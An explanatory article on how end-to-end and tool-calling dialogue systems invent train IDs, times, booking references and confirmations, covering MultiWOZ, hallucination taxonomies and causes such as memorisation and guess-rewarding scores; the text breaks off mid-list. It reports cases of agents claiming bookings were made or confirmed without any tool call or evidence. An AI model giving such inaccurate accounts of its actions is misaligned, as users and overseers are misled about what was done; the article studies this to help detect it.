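# Invented train IDs, times and booking details in end-to-end task-oriented dialogue

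## How does a dialogue system answer a question about trains?

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that converses with a person to help them reach a concrete goal, such as booking a train, a restaurant table or a hotel room. Unlike a general chatbot, it should take most of its facts from a database, which research papers also call a knowledge base. Each row of the database is a record, such as one train with its ID, times and price. A named field in a record is called a slot, and its content is called a value. For example, "departure time" is a slot and 13:01 is a value.

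Engineers traditionally built task-oriented dialogue systems from several parts. Since about 2017, researchers have also built end-to-end models, in which a single neural network takes in the conversation and produces the reply. These models write fluently, but they sometimes include a train ID, time or booking reference that the database does not support. How these errors can arise depends on how facts get from the database into the reply, which a short conversation can illustrate.

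### A train to Birmingham

*Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (Nekvinda and Dušek, 2021) includes a conversation, PMUL1266, in which a user wants a train that will arrive at Birmingham New Street by 16:15. The system asks for the day, and the user says they are travelling on Friday from Cambridge. The system offers TR2716, which leaves Cambridge at 13:01, arrives at 15:44, takes 163 minutes and costs 75.10 pounds. The user asks to book for three people. The system replies that it has booked the train for 225.3 and gives the reference AS5SBC8P. The user then asks about Queens' College.

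A person wrote the system's replies in PMUL1266. The dialogue belongs to MultiWOZ, a set of 10,438 written conversations about travel and venues around Cambridge that has become the field's usual benchmark. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) describes how 1,249 crowd workers produced the set. One worker played a tourist and followed written instructions, such as what kind of hotel to look for and how many nights to book. Another, the "wizard", played a clerk at an information desk. The wizard entered the tourist's wishes in a web form, which searched the database, and wrote a reply from the records it returned. The saved form entries became training labels, because they show what the tourist had asked for at each point.

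A program that replaces the clerk has to follow the same steps. It first reads the request and updates the belief state, a running list of the slots and values the user has asked for. *MultiWOZ 2.2* (Zang, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020), a corrected release of the data, defines six slots for trains: destination, departure, day, number of people, "arrive by" and "leave at". After the user's first message, the list should hold destination = Birmingham New Street and arrive by = 16:15. The second message adds departure = Cambridge and day = Friday, and the booking request adds people = 3.

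People also make mistakes when recording belief states. In the previous release of MultiWOZ, Zang and colleagues found belief states with values that had not yet appeared in the conversation, in 3,128 turns across 948 dialogues. In one of them, the clerk gives a train's arrival time as 12:08, but the label is 12:15, rounded to the quarter hour. A model trained on such labels is partly being trained to change times.

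The system then turns the belief state into a query, a formal search request to the database. Here the query is for every Friday train from Cambridge to Birmingham New Street that arrives by 16:15. The database software returns exactly the records that meet these conditions, so the same query on the same table always gives the same result. The system uses that result to decide whether to ask for a missing detail, offer a train, make a booking or report that nothing fits, and then it writes the reply.

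The specifics in the clerk's two replies about the train do not all have the same source.

| Detail in the reply | Where it should come from |
|---|---|
| TR2716 | the ID slot of one record |
| Cambridge, Birmingham | the user's request, which the record matches |
| 13:01 and 15:44 | the departure and arrival slots of that same record |
| 163 minutes | the record's travel-time slot, or the subtraction 15:44 − 13:01 |
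| 75.10 pounds | the record's price slot |
| "I booked the train" | a confirmation from the booking software |
| 225.3 | arithmetic: 3 × 75.10 = 225.30, with the 3 from the user |
| AS5SBC8P | the booking software, which issues the reference |

The total of 225.3 is correct even though it need not appear in any record. But nobody could work out the booking reference from the database or the earlier conversation. The MultiWOZ database also has no information about whether a booking is available, as Nekvinda and Dušek point out. During data collection, the clerks sometimes had instructions to refuse a booking at one time and accept it on changed terms. The training conversations therefore contain both confirmations and refusals, and nothing in the database distinguishes them.

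### Separate modules

The traditional design gives each step its own component. *End-to-end Task-oriented Dialogue*, a survey of the field by Qin, Pan and colleagues (2023), lists four. Language understanding extracts the intent and the slots from "I would like to leave Friday from Cambridge". State tracking merges them into the belief state. A dialogue policy picks the next action, and language generation turns that action into a sentence. Developers write these components by hand or train each one on labelled examples, and the database query between them is ordinary software.

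This arrangement makes it fairly easy to keep the facts in a reply consistent. Qin, Liu and colleagues observe in *Entity-Consistent End-to-end Task-Oriented Dialogue System with KB Retriever* (2019) that the values a query returns typically come from a single row. If the reply takes its ID, times and price from the row for TR2716, they all describe the same train.

In this design, a mistake in an early component passes to all the later ones. Suppose the state tracker records 15:15 where the user wrote 16:15. The query then runs without an error but excludes TR2716, which arrives at 15:44. The system may tell the user that no train fits, which accurately reports the results of a search for the wrong time. In their 2023 survey, Qin and colleagues list this error propagation as one of two main drawbacks of the design. The other is that separately trained components cannot share what they have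 learned.

Many of the systems that researchers compared on MultiWOZ between 2018 and 2022 keep the steps but train the components together. In the survey's notation, with H for the conversation so far and KB for the database, such a system works in three stages:

- B = f(H): the model generates the belief state B from the conversation.
- D = query(B, KB): the belief state retrieves the matching records D.
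- S = f(H, B, D, A): the model generates the reply S from the conversation, the belief state, the records and a chosen action A.

The model learns the stages marked f. The query in the middle is still a lookup, which is not differentiable, so training cannot pass corrections backwards through it. The model therefore needs labelled belief states to learn from.

These systems usually generate a reply with placeholders, which papers call a delexicalised reply. The network writes something like "[train_id] will leave [departure] at [leave_at]", and a separate program replaces each placeholder with a value from the database or the belief state. The network therefore doesn't generate the times itself, although the replacement step can also fail. The usual MultiWOZ scores are calculated on these placeholder replies. Inform measures whether the system offered a suitable item, and Success measures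 whether it also gave everything the user requested.

### A network that reads the database through learned weights

*Key-Value Retrieval Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Eric, Krishnan and colleagues, 2017) presents a network that does without the belief state, because labelling it takes extra work and the database query interrupts training. The network takes the conversation H and the whole database KB as input and produces the reply S = f(H, KB) without a query.

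To train it, they collected the dataset that later papers call KVRET, which contains 3,031 conversations between a driver and an in-car assistant about calendar appointments, weather and nearby places. Crowd workers again played both parts. For each conversation, the worker playing the assistant had a private table of six or seven rows, far smaller than a railway timetable.

The network first breaks each record into triples of subject, relation and object. The record for TR2716 would become (TR2716, departure time, 13:01), (TR2716, arrival time, 15:44), and so on. The subject and relation together form the key, and the object is the value. Networks represent words as lists of numbers, or vectors, and the vector kⱼ for the j-th key is the sum of the vectors of its subject and relation. At every step of writing the reply, the network compares each key with h, a vector that summarises the reply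 so far, and calculates a score:

uⱼ = rᵀ tanh(W₂ tanh(W₁[kⱼ, h]))

Here r, W₁ and W₂ are weights that the network learns from example conversations. The scores then join those of the ordinary vocabulary:

o = U[h, h′] + v

The term U[h, h′] scores the possible next words, using a second vector h′ that summarises the relevant parts of the conversation. The vector v contains the scores uⱼ at the positions that belong to database values and zero everywhere else. A final function turns o into probabilities, and the network outputs the most probable item. In the 2017 system that item is a token such as "meeting_time", and as a last step the program looks up the stored value, say 5pm. The network has learned to choose the entry, and it can choose the wrong one.

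That choice happens afresh at every position in the sentence. In the formula that Qin and colleagues gave in 2019, the probability of a whole reply y is a product over its words:

p(y | x, KB) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, KB)

where x is the conversation. Each factor depends on the words already written, so a well-trained network will tend to follow "TR2716" with that train's own departure time. The formula contains no rule that it must. Their example comes from the in-car data, where attention over the whole table can yield "Valero is located at 899 Ames Ct". Valero is a petrol station at 200 Alester Ave, and the address in the sentence belongs to a hospital one row further down. The equivalent for trains is a reply that gives TR2716 the departure time of another service. This is a mixed-record error: both values are in the database, and the statement that joins them is false.

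The network in this design outputs only text, so writing "I booked the train" would not book anything unless developers connected the network to other software.

### A language model that makes tool calls

Current systems mostly rely on large language models, general text-generating networks like those behind ChatGPT, which can handle a booking conversation without special training. Hudeček and Dušek (2023), in *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, tried five of them in an early version of this approach. On every turn, their program called the model first to identify the topic, then to update the belief state, and finally to write a reply with placeholders. The program itself queried the database between the second and third calls.

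They used MultiWOZ and Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD), a set of more than 22,000 conversations across 18 domains. SGD has search results attached to its conversations but no real database. *Where is the context?* (2020) explains that the MultiWOZ wizard chose what to reply, whereas crowd workers for SGD reworded messages whose content was already fixed by a schema, a formal description of the task.

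The 2023 results give some idea of how much depends on the belief state. With a few examples in its instructions, ChatGPT got the complete belief state right in 27% of MultiWOZ turns, compared with 60% for the best specialised model. Its Success rate was 44% with its own belief states and 68% when Hudeček and Dušek supplied the correct ones. Today's models are far stronger than the ChatGPT of 2023, but they still depend on the belief state, because even an exact search can return the wrong trains if the request is wrong.

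In that experiment the surrounding program decided when to search. With tool calling, the model's own output settles it. A tool call is a structured request to outside software, and the developer supplies a list of available tools with the inputs that each one needs. *TicketTalk* (2020) describes a forerunner for buying tickets, in which a single model generated both the replies and the calls. In the current form, as OpenAI's *Function calling* sets it out, the application sends the conversation and the list of tools to the model, and the model returns a call. The application runs the call and sends the result back, and the model returns either a reply for the user or another call. For the Birmingham trip the first call might look like this:

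`search_trains(departure="Cambridge", destination="Birmingham New Street", day="Friday", arrive_by="16:15")`

The search call's arguments hold the same information as the belief state. The search would return the record for TR2716, perhaps with others, and the model would write the offer. Once the user agreed, a second call such as `book_train(train_id="TR2716", people=3)` would return the booking reference. *When the Database Fails* (2026) describes this sequence of intent, query and grounded reply as the standard pipeline of modern booking agents.

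Ordinary software carries out the search and the booking exactly, but a learned model generates everything around them, including the decision to make a call at all. *ToolCritic* (2025) presents a model for detecting tool-use errors. Its error categories include making up information instead of getting it from a tool call, making a call too early, and making a call with wrong arguments. Developers can move some of the model's work into ordinary code. OpenAI advises them not to have the model fill in arguments that the application already has. For example, an application that remembers which train the user accepted could pass TR2716 directly to the booking software, so the model could not introduce an error in the ID.

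The model also writes the final reply as new text. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset for detecting invented content in such replies, collects answers that models wrote when given the user's question, the tool call and the tool's result, with no further calls allowed. When such an answer contains 13:01, the model has generated those characters with the record in its input, whereas in a placeholder reply a program copies them into a marked position.

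A model cannot book a train by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model never runs anything on its own. It can describe an action such as updating a record, but only a tool can perform it. The sentence "I booked the train" and the call that books the train are therefore separate outputs, and an application that does not compare them will show the user the sentence whether or not the model made the call.

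## What counts as a fabricated detail?

A fabricated detail is a specific piece of information, such as a time or a reference number, that a reply states as fact without support from the database, the conversation or a valid inference from them. Most papers call this a hallucination, but they use that word for several faults and do not always agree on what each one includes.

The timetable below is an illustration. TR2716 is the train from the MultiWOZ conversation, and the other four are imaginary.

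| ID | Day | From | To | Departs | Arrives | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR1408 | Friday | Cambridge | Birmingham New Street | 11:01 | 13:44 | £75.10 |
| TR2716 | Friday | Cambridge | Birmingham New Street | 13:01 | 15:44 | £75.10 |
| TR3352 | Friday | Cambridge | Birmingham New Street | 15:01 | 17:44 | £75.10 |
| TR4190 | Saturday | Cambridge | Birmingham New Street | 12:01 | 14:44 | £60.08 |
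| TR5627 | Friday | Cambridge | London King's Cross | 13:00 | 13:51 | £23.60 |

Suppose the user wants to go from Cambridge to Birmingham New Street on Friday and arrive by 16:15. Two trains fit, TR1408 and TR2716. Each of these replies would be wrong in a different way:

| Reply | What actually holds | Error |
|---|---|---|
| "TR9041 leaves at 13:01 and arrives at 15:44." | No train has the ID TR9041. | Nonexistent ID |
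| "TR1408 leaves at 13:01." | TR1408 leaves at 11:01. The time 13:01 belongs to TR2716. | Mixed-record error |
| "Sorry, no trains fit your request." | Two trains fit. | False "no trains" |
| "I booked TR2716 for three people. Your reference is K7QW2MXD." | The system made no booking. | False confirmation |
| "TR4190 leaves at 12:01 and arrives at 14:44." | Both times are correct, but TR4190 runs on Saturday. | True statement about the wrong train |

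The mixed-record error is harder to notice than the nonexistent ID. Both TR1408 and 13:01 are in the timetable, so a program that looked up each value separately would find nothing wrong, yet a passenger who relied on the reply would reach the platform two hours late. "No trains fit" is a claim about the whole set of search results, so it has to be checked against all of them. A false count, such as "five trains fit", is the same kind of error.

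### When the query is wrong

The reply about TR4190 contains no fabricated detail. The belief state probably had day = Saturday, so the database software searched for Saturday trains, and the reply matched the result.

To fix this fault, a developer has to correct the query, either by improving how the system tracks the request or by having it repeat the day back to the user. A reply that began "On Saturday" would at least let the user spot the mistake. Making the model copy from the search results, or comparing the reply with them before the user sees it, can reduce the other errors about trains but would not change the reply about TR4190, which already agrees with the results. If the model instead wrote "On Friday, TR4190 leaves at 12:01", joining the user's day to a Saturday record, the statement would be false and the day would be a fabricated detail.

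The reply alone does not always show which fault occurred. "No trains fit" is a misreport if a correct search returned two trains, but it can accurately report the results of a search for the wrong arrival time. Telling these cases apart requires checking the query and its results.

An agent can also invent details in the queries it sends. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026), a test of voice agents for customer service, uses a language model to judge each conversation by written rules. One rule covers tool-call inputs that neither the user's words nor the results of earlier calls can explain. If the user never named a day and the agent filled in "Saturday", the judge should flag the value even if the search finds the right train. The rules treat an invented input as a minor fault in a harmless search, but a serious one in a call that changes records, such as a booking.

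Whether a wrong query counts as the model's error also depends on what input the model received. In a system that first turns speech into text, the language model receives only the transcript. If the user says "Kin" and the transcript has "Kim", the judge should not count "Kim" as the model's error. Speech recognition errors do count against a model that takes in the audio directly.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

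Researchers most often classify hallucinations by how the output relates to its source. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) call output that contradicts the source an intrinsic hallucination, and output that the source neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic one. In dialogue, the source is the conversation so far, the external knowledge given to the system, or both.

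Their example for task-oriented dialogue uses an instruction to describe the Pickwick Hotel as moderately priced. "The hotel named Pickwick Hotel is in a high price range" is intrinsic, because it contradicts the instruction. "The Pickwick Hotel in San Diego" is extrinsic, because the instruction doesn't include a city, although the hotel may well be there.

Ji and colleagues say that in systems built from separate modules, intrinsic hallucination occurs at the step that turns a planned action into a sentence. They thought end-to-end models might also produce extrinsic hallucinations, but in 2022 called this possibility "less explored". In their example, a system for recommending hotels in Hong Kong offers the Raffles Hotel in the Central district, although its database has no such hotel and the real Raffles Hotel is in Singapore.

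In the train example, "TR1408 leaves at 13:01" is intrinsic, since the record gives 11:01. The classification of TR9041 depends on whether the timetable is complete. If it lists only some of the trains that run, TR9041 could exist, and the ID is extrinsic, like the Raffles Hotel. If it lists every train, TR9041 does not exist, and the reply contradicts the source. Booking databases usually work on this second assumption, which computer scientists call the closed-world assumption. A model given only a few search results cannot apply it, because it does not have the rest of the timetable.

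Another version of the distinction avoids this question. Ji and colleagues report that Dziri and colleagues defined the two terms using triples of subject, relation and object, which the 2017 in-car network also used to break up its records. An intrinsic hallucination misuses the subject or object of a triple, as when a response gives TR2716's departure time for TR1408. An extrinsic hallucination has no corresponding valid triple, as with any statement about TR9041.

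The definitions have since changed. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for large language models, defines extrinsic hallucination relative to the model's training data and intrinsic hallucination relative to its input. Under that definition, unsupported content can be intrinsic even if the input does not contradict it. If a model had the search results in its input and still wrote "TR9041", the error would probably be intrinsic. A percentage of "extrinsic hallucinations" in a 2022 paper may therefore cover different errors from one in a 2025 paper.

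Both definitions concern agreement with a source. Ji and colleagues call this faithfulness and reserve factuality for agreement with the world. If the railway moved TR2716 to 13:10 and nobody updated the database, the reply "TR2716 leaves at 13:01" would be faithful but not factual. The model would have given the passenger a wrong time without fabricating it.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Don't be Contradicted with Anything! CI-ToD*, sort errors by which part of the input the reply conflicts with. Their definitions come with a dataset of labelled replies from the in-car conversations:

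- **User query inconsistency:** the reply conflicts with the user's latest message.
- **Dialogue history inconsistency:** the reply conflicts with something earlier in the conversation.
- **Knowledge base inconsistency:** the reply conflicts with the database.

One reply can have all three faults. In their example, the driver and the assistant have been discussing the Valero petrol station, and the driver asks for directions there that avoid heavy traffic. The assistant offers a route to Willows Market, "even though with heavy traffic". Willows Market is neither the place the driver asked for nor the one they had been discussing, and the database lists no traffic there.

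The two sets of terms apply to the train replies as follows:

| Error | Intrinsic or extrinsic (2022 definitions) | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent ID | Extrinsic, or intrinsic if the timetable is complete | Database |
| Mixed-record error | Intrinsic | Database |
| False "no trains" | Intrinsic | Database |
| False confirmation | Extrinsic, if the timetable is the only source | None of the three |
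| True statement about the wrong train | Neither | Latest message or earlier conversation |

The label for the Saturday train depends on when the user mentioned Friday. The reply has a user query inconsistency if Friday was in the latest message, or a dialogue history inconsistency if it was two messages earlier. This makes the three labels useful for finding wrong queries, which the intrinsic and extrinsic classes miss. But none of them clearly covers a false confirmation, because the reply reports the booking the user asked for and the timetable has no booking information that could contradict it.

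### What a reply may add

A reply can contain values that are in no record without fabricating anything. The rules that Bogavelli and colleagues give their judge accept an arrival time calculated from a departure time and a duration. A reply could therefore give TR2716's arrival time even if the record contained only those two values. The judge should also accept:

- a change of format, such as 16:40 to 4:40 PM
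- a standard code for a place, such as ORD for Chicago O'Hare
- a shorter list that leaves out flights arriving after the user's limit
- the inference that a flight has left, if its departure time has passed and its status shows no cancellation.

A detail calculated from tool results has to be calculated correctly. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examines simulated airline conversations. One agent gave a total of $282 when the tool results implied $542. Another told a customer that a 23:00 flight would leave at 5:00 PM. Changing the format of a time is legitimate, but this conversion was six hours off.

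Cao and colleagues express their own rule for reported data as a formula. A conversation passes if, at every turn t,

data in Aₜ ⊆ O≤ₜ

where Aₜ is the agent's message and O≤ₜ is everything the tools have returned up to that point. The symbol ⊆ means that each item on the left must also be on the right. Taken literally, this would reject the correct total of £225.30 for three tickets, because no tool returned that number. In practice they are less strict, since they compare an agent's total with the one its tool results imply. They also use a language model as the judge, and some of its false alarms came from differences in wording, such as "forfeited" against "non-refundable".

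General knowledge is harder to judge than arithmetic. Bogavelli and colleagues allow statements about standard check-in times, for example, if they are reasonable and no tool result contradicts them. They also allow hedged advice, such as suggesting that the user verify something at the counter. A claim about usual check-in times would be an extrinsic hallucination under the definitions of Ji and colleagues, though they note that extrinsic content can be true and even helpful. For a booking system, it seems sensible to allow a general remark about arriving early but not an invented platform number. The platform is a fact about one train, and a plausible guess could send the passenger to the wrong place.

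### Why bookings are a special case

Unlike a departure time, a booking reference usually does not exist until the booking software issues it. *BehaviorPilot* (2026), a paper on creating training data for agents that use tools, includes code for a simulated flight-booking tool. When an agent calls it, the tool calculates the price and checks for a duplicate booking. It then creates a confirmation code, removes the seats from the inventory and stores the booking.

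"I booked the train" is therefore a claim about an action, and the evidence for it is the record of what the system did. Cao and colleagues assess such claims separately from the accuracy of reported data. Their "execution consistency" test checks whether the agent's claims match the tool calls it made, and one of its error codes is CLAIMED_NOT_EXECUTED. They class an invented confirmation number as a data error. The false confirmation in the example would fail both tests, because the model made no booking call and no tool returned K7QW2MXD.

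Wording also matters, since "I'll book that now" is a promise and becomes misleading only if no booking follows. Bogavelli and colleagues instruct their simulated callers to stay on the line after such a sentence until the agent reports a result, such as a confirmation code.

Some confirmations are unsupported but cannot be shown to be false. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent booking flights through a website. The agent clicked on the page and wrote "Perfect!" without checking what the page then showed. It then created two calendar entries marked "confirmed" and told the user that the booking was complete, still without verifying it. Under the definition used here, "confirmed" is a fabricated detail whether or not the airline had the booking, because the agent had no evidence for it.

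A confirmation can also come too early. *DialFork* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "procedural hallucination" for a conversation that departs from its required steps, even if every sentence in it is true. In one example, the system announces "Your viewing is booked!" when the user has given only a name and has not yet chosen a flat to view. If a system really did book TR2716 before the user agreed to it, the fault would be the unauthorised booking. The confirmation would be true, so a check for fabricated details should pass it.

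Papers also differ in how broadly they define a false confirmation. For *When the Database Fails*, human annotators looked for "false commitments", which were any booking, confirmation or specific database result that the agent claimed but the database had not returned. An invented train ID would meet that definition, but the automatic version of the measure would miss it because it detects only explicit booking language. The automatic rate could therefore be low even if the agent invented many trains.

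MultiWOZ makes false confirmations particularly hard to study because its original database has no information on booking availability. Nekvinda and Dušek found that researchers handled this gap in two ways. Some gave their systems the human clerk's decision to accept or refuse the booking, taken from the annotated conversations, even during evaluation. Others ignored availability and let their systems behave randomly. Neither approach makes a real booking, so the benchmark has nothing to check the sentence "I booked the train" against.

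## Why does a model write a train time that is not in the database?

A neural dialogue model writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. As in the formula that Qin and colleagues gave, each token's probability depends on the conversation x, the database KB and the tokens already written, y₁ to yₜ₋₁. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the replies in the training data as probable as possible. The usual way to do this is to minimise a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

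L = −∑ₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, KB)

Suppose the clerk's reply in the training data is "TR2716 leaves at 13:01", and the network gives 13:01 a probability of 0.8. That token adds −log 0.8, or about 0.22, to the loss. The loss would be the same whether the remaining 0.2 went to 11:01, when another train leaves, or to 13:07, when no train does, because the calculation doesn't compare the time with the database record.

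Training therefore rewards likely text. Networks tend to learn to read the right record because that is often the easiest way to predict what the clerk wrote. But if something else predicts the clerk's words equally well, or if those words disagree with the record, the network can learn a different method. Several explanations for invented times build on this, some with much better evidence than others.

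### Strings with no pattern

Grammar makes most of a reply easy to predict. After "TR2716 leaves", the next word is very probably "at". But nothing about a Friday trip from Cambridge to Birmingham implies the number 2716 or the time 13:01. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) calls such facts arbitrary, meaning that no rule determines them. A model can state an arbitrary fact reliably only if it learned the fact in training or can copy it from its input.

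When a model copies digit by digit, a small error rate per digit becomes a larger one per reply. An offer of TR2716, leaving at 13:01 and arriving at 15:44, contains twelve digits. If the model copies each one correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all twelve are right is 0.99¹² ≈ 0.886, so about 11% of replies would contain at least one wrong digit. Adding the travel time of 163 minutes and the price of 75.10 pounds brings the total to 19 digits and the share of faulty replies to about 17%. At 99.9% accuracy per digit, the twelve-digit offer would be wrong only 1.2% of the time.

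The 99% is an assumed figure, and real errors may cluster. Some networks cannot make this mistake at all. The 2017 in-car network chose a whole table entry in one step, so it could pick the wrong time but could not change a digit of the right one.

If the record is missing from the input, the model has nothing to copy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, calculate how often a model should then be wrong. They consider a language model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to imitate a large collection of text. Their standard example is people's birthdays. The key quantity is the singleton rate, sr: the number of questions whose answer occurs exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. With at least 99% probability, the model's error rate satisfies

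err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The term min|E| is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for a birthday. The term with N shrinks as the training data grows. The last term, δ, measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. If many items in a sample occur only once, the sample probably missed many more.

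Kalai and colleagues' wider proof relies on the fact that any language model can be used as a classifier, which labels an answer valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. They show that the model's rate of wrong answers is at least roughly twice the rate at which this classifier mislabels answers. A model that cannot separate true train times from false ones must therefore sometimes write false ones, even if every statement in its training data is true.

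Booking references are an extreme case. A reference such as AS5SBC8P has eight characters, and 26 letters and ten digits allow about 2.8 trillion such strings. A network trained on complete replies can learn that a string of this form follows "your reference is", but it cannot learn which string the booking software will issue next. Without a booking result in its input, the network will most likely produce an invented reference that looks right.

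The bound does not transfer directly to a model that has the timetable in its input, because the model can copy TR2716's departure time from there. But a model can still reply incorrectly when the answer is in its input. When Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. One difficulty is that the model receives the word in chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, counted correctly. Counting letters is a different task from copying a time, so the result makes copying errors plausible but does not show how common they are.

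### Scores that reward a guess

A model could avoid inventing a time by replying that it does not have one. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this, because most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Under this scoring, a model that has narrowed a departure time to five equally likely candidates scores 0.2 points on average by naming one and zero by admitting uncertainty.

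As a remedy, they propose stating a confidence threshold t in the test's instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points, so the one-in-five guess would score an average of 0.2 − 0.8 × 9 = −7 points.

The incentive follows from simple arithmetic, but it is less certain how much of the invention in deployed models it explains, because the paper does not train a model under both scoring rules and compare the results. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the same work, stresses that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that would never hallucinate. It answers from a fixed database, which a booking system already has, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know".

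### Attention divided between two trains

In the networks of 2017 to 2019, attention over the database gives every record some weight. Take two of the Friday trains to Birmingham from the illustrative timetable, and suppose that the network gives TR2716 a weight of 0.55 and TR1408 a weight of 0.45. If it draws the ID and the departure time independently with these weights, the possible results are:

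| ID from | Time from | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| TR2716 | TR2716 | 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% |
| TR1408 | TR1408 | 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% |
| TR2716 | TR1408 | 0.55 × 0.45 = 24.75% |
| TR1408 | TR2716 | 0.45 × 0.55 = 24.75% |

The ID and the time don't match in 49.5% of replies, even though every value is real. If the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, this mismatch would occur in about 2% of replies. It becomes more common with more candidates, and with three equally weighted trains it would occur in two-thirds of replies.

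Real networks do better than this for two reasons. Writing "TR2716" should raise the weight of that train's own time, and many systems take the most probable token at each step instead of drawing at random. If the weights stayed constant, such a system would take both the ID and the time from TR2716. It makes a mixed-record error only if the order of the two trains changes between steps, which is more likely when their weights are close. For example, TR2716 might lead by 0.55 to 0.45 when the network writes the ID but trail by 0.48 to 0.52 when it writes the time.

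Most replies have little need for this freedom to switch records. Qin and colleagues found that a single database row could support more than 80% of the replies in their data, but a network that makes a new choice for each word can still use several rows.

*Disentangling Language and Knowledge in Task-Oriented Dialogs* (Raghu, Gupta and Mausam, 2018) includes replies that fit this explanation. In one conversation, a user asks for the address of a Pizza Hut in Fen Ditton, near Cambridge. A network called Mem2Seq names the right restaurant but gives an address on Barnwell Road and a phone number, neither of which matches the record. In another, the system has just suggested an expensive Thai restaurant in Bangkok, and the user asks where it is. Three networks give the address of a different expensive Thai restaurant in the city.

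Every restaurant in the Bangkok example was new to the networks. Raghu and colleagues explain that the networks could not identify the right one among several unfamiliar names in the table, and in effect picked an address at random. These examples show that networks give mismatched details, but not that divided attention caused each mismatch. Establishing the cause would require looking at the attention weights at the moment of the error.

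### Values memorised in training

A network can also write a time or place because it was common in the training data. MultiWOZ makes this hard to detect. Nekvinda and Dušek compared the 1,000 test conversations with the rest of the data and found that 174 of the test goals, the instructions given to the person playing the tourist, also occur in the training or validation data. Every slot-value pair in the test conversations also appears in the rest of the data. They conclude that a system could in theory memorise the entire database and never consult it. Such a system would still do well on the test, but it would give outdated times after a timetable change.

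The loss does little to prevent memorisation. In the networks that Raghu and colleagues studied, the probability of a word w has two parts:

p(w) = g · P_g(w) + (1 − g) · P_c(w)

P_g is the probability of generating the word from the network's own vocabulary, P_c is the probability of copying it from the input, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that balances the two. If 13:01 is in both the vocabulary and the record, either generating or copying can give it a high probability. A network that has memorised the time can therefore reach as low a loss as one that copies it.

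To distinguish memorising from copying, Raghu and colleagues replaced names and other values in the test conversations and their databases with ones that were not in the training data, starting with 10% of the values and rising in steps of 10% to all of them. On the in-car conversations, Mem2Seq's BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a human reply, fell from 10.3 with the original values to 5.93 with entirely new ones. With half the values replaced, the number of Mem2Seq replies out of 100 that people judged useful fell from 38 to 26 on the in-car data, and from 51 to 35 on a set of restaurant conversations.

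Much of the difference must come from how a network has learned to produce values, not just from unfamiliar names making a conversation harder. A network that Raghu and colleagues had designed to copy values from the database lost only 7.6% of its BLEU score in the same test, and people found more of its replies useful with the unfamiliar names than before.

They also removed one part of their training method at a time. In a simple artificial task, the network trained without a step that discouraged memorising still answered every question correctly with familiar restaurants, but its accuracy dropped to 79.2% with new ones, compared with 100% for the full method.

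Some replies show where the wrong value came from. One test user wanted an affordable Vietnamese restaurant in Tokyo, and none of the restaurants in the table had appeared in training. A network with no copying mechanism offered a moderately priced British restaurant in London from its training data.

Qian, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ*, looked for the same problem in belief states. They use the term entity bias for data in which a few values are far more common than the rest. Cambridge accounts for about 50% of train destinations in MultiWOZ, although there are 13 possible destinations. To compare slots, they calculated a normalised entropy:

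H = ∑ᵢ rᵢ log_R(1/rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the share of the i-th value and R is the number of possible values. The result is 0 if one value accounts for every case and 1 if all values are equally common. Train destinations score 0.753, departure times 0.801, arrival times 0.850 and days 0.999. A model can therefore do fairly well by guessing "Cambridge" as the destination, but gains almost nothing by guessing a day.

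In one test conversation, a user told SimpleTOD, a dialogue model based on the language model GPT-2, that they would travel on Wednesday. SimpleTOD recorded the day correctly but also added destination = Cambridge, although nobody had mentioned Cambridge.

Qian and colleagues then replaced the names and other values in the test conversations with unseen ones from the Schema-Guided Dialogue data. They tested BART, a language model with about 400 million parameters that they had trained to write belief states. Its joint goal accuracy, the percentage of turns in which every slot is right, fell from 56.0% to 27.0%. In one conversation the user had agreed to stay at the "hotel kings cross", but BART recorded "a and b guest house".

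Some of the 29-point fall may have a cause other than memorisation. The new values came from another dataset, and long, unfamiliar names such as "best western of long beach" could be harder to copy correctly. Qian and colleagues call memorisation a potential cause. But their examples show the model writing values that never appear in the conversation, and Raghu and colleagues found the same behaviour in complete replies, so the case for memorisation in networks of this period is strong.

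### Training data with unsupported values

The loss treats every training example as correct. If the clerk wrote 13:10 and the record has 13:01, copying from the record increases the loss, so training makes the network less likely to copy.

The audit of MultiWOZ by Zang and colleagues shows how common unsupported values are in the belief-state labels. The 948 affected conversations are about 9% of the dataset. They sort the errors into four types:

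- **Early markups:** the label contains something that the clerk mentions only later. A user asks for moderately priced British food, and the label already names the restaurant One Seven, which the clerk is about to suggest.
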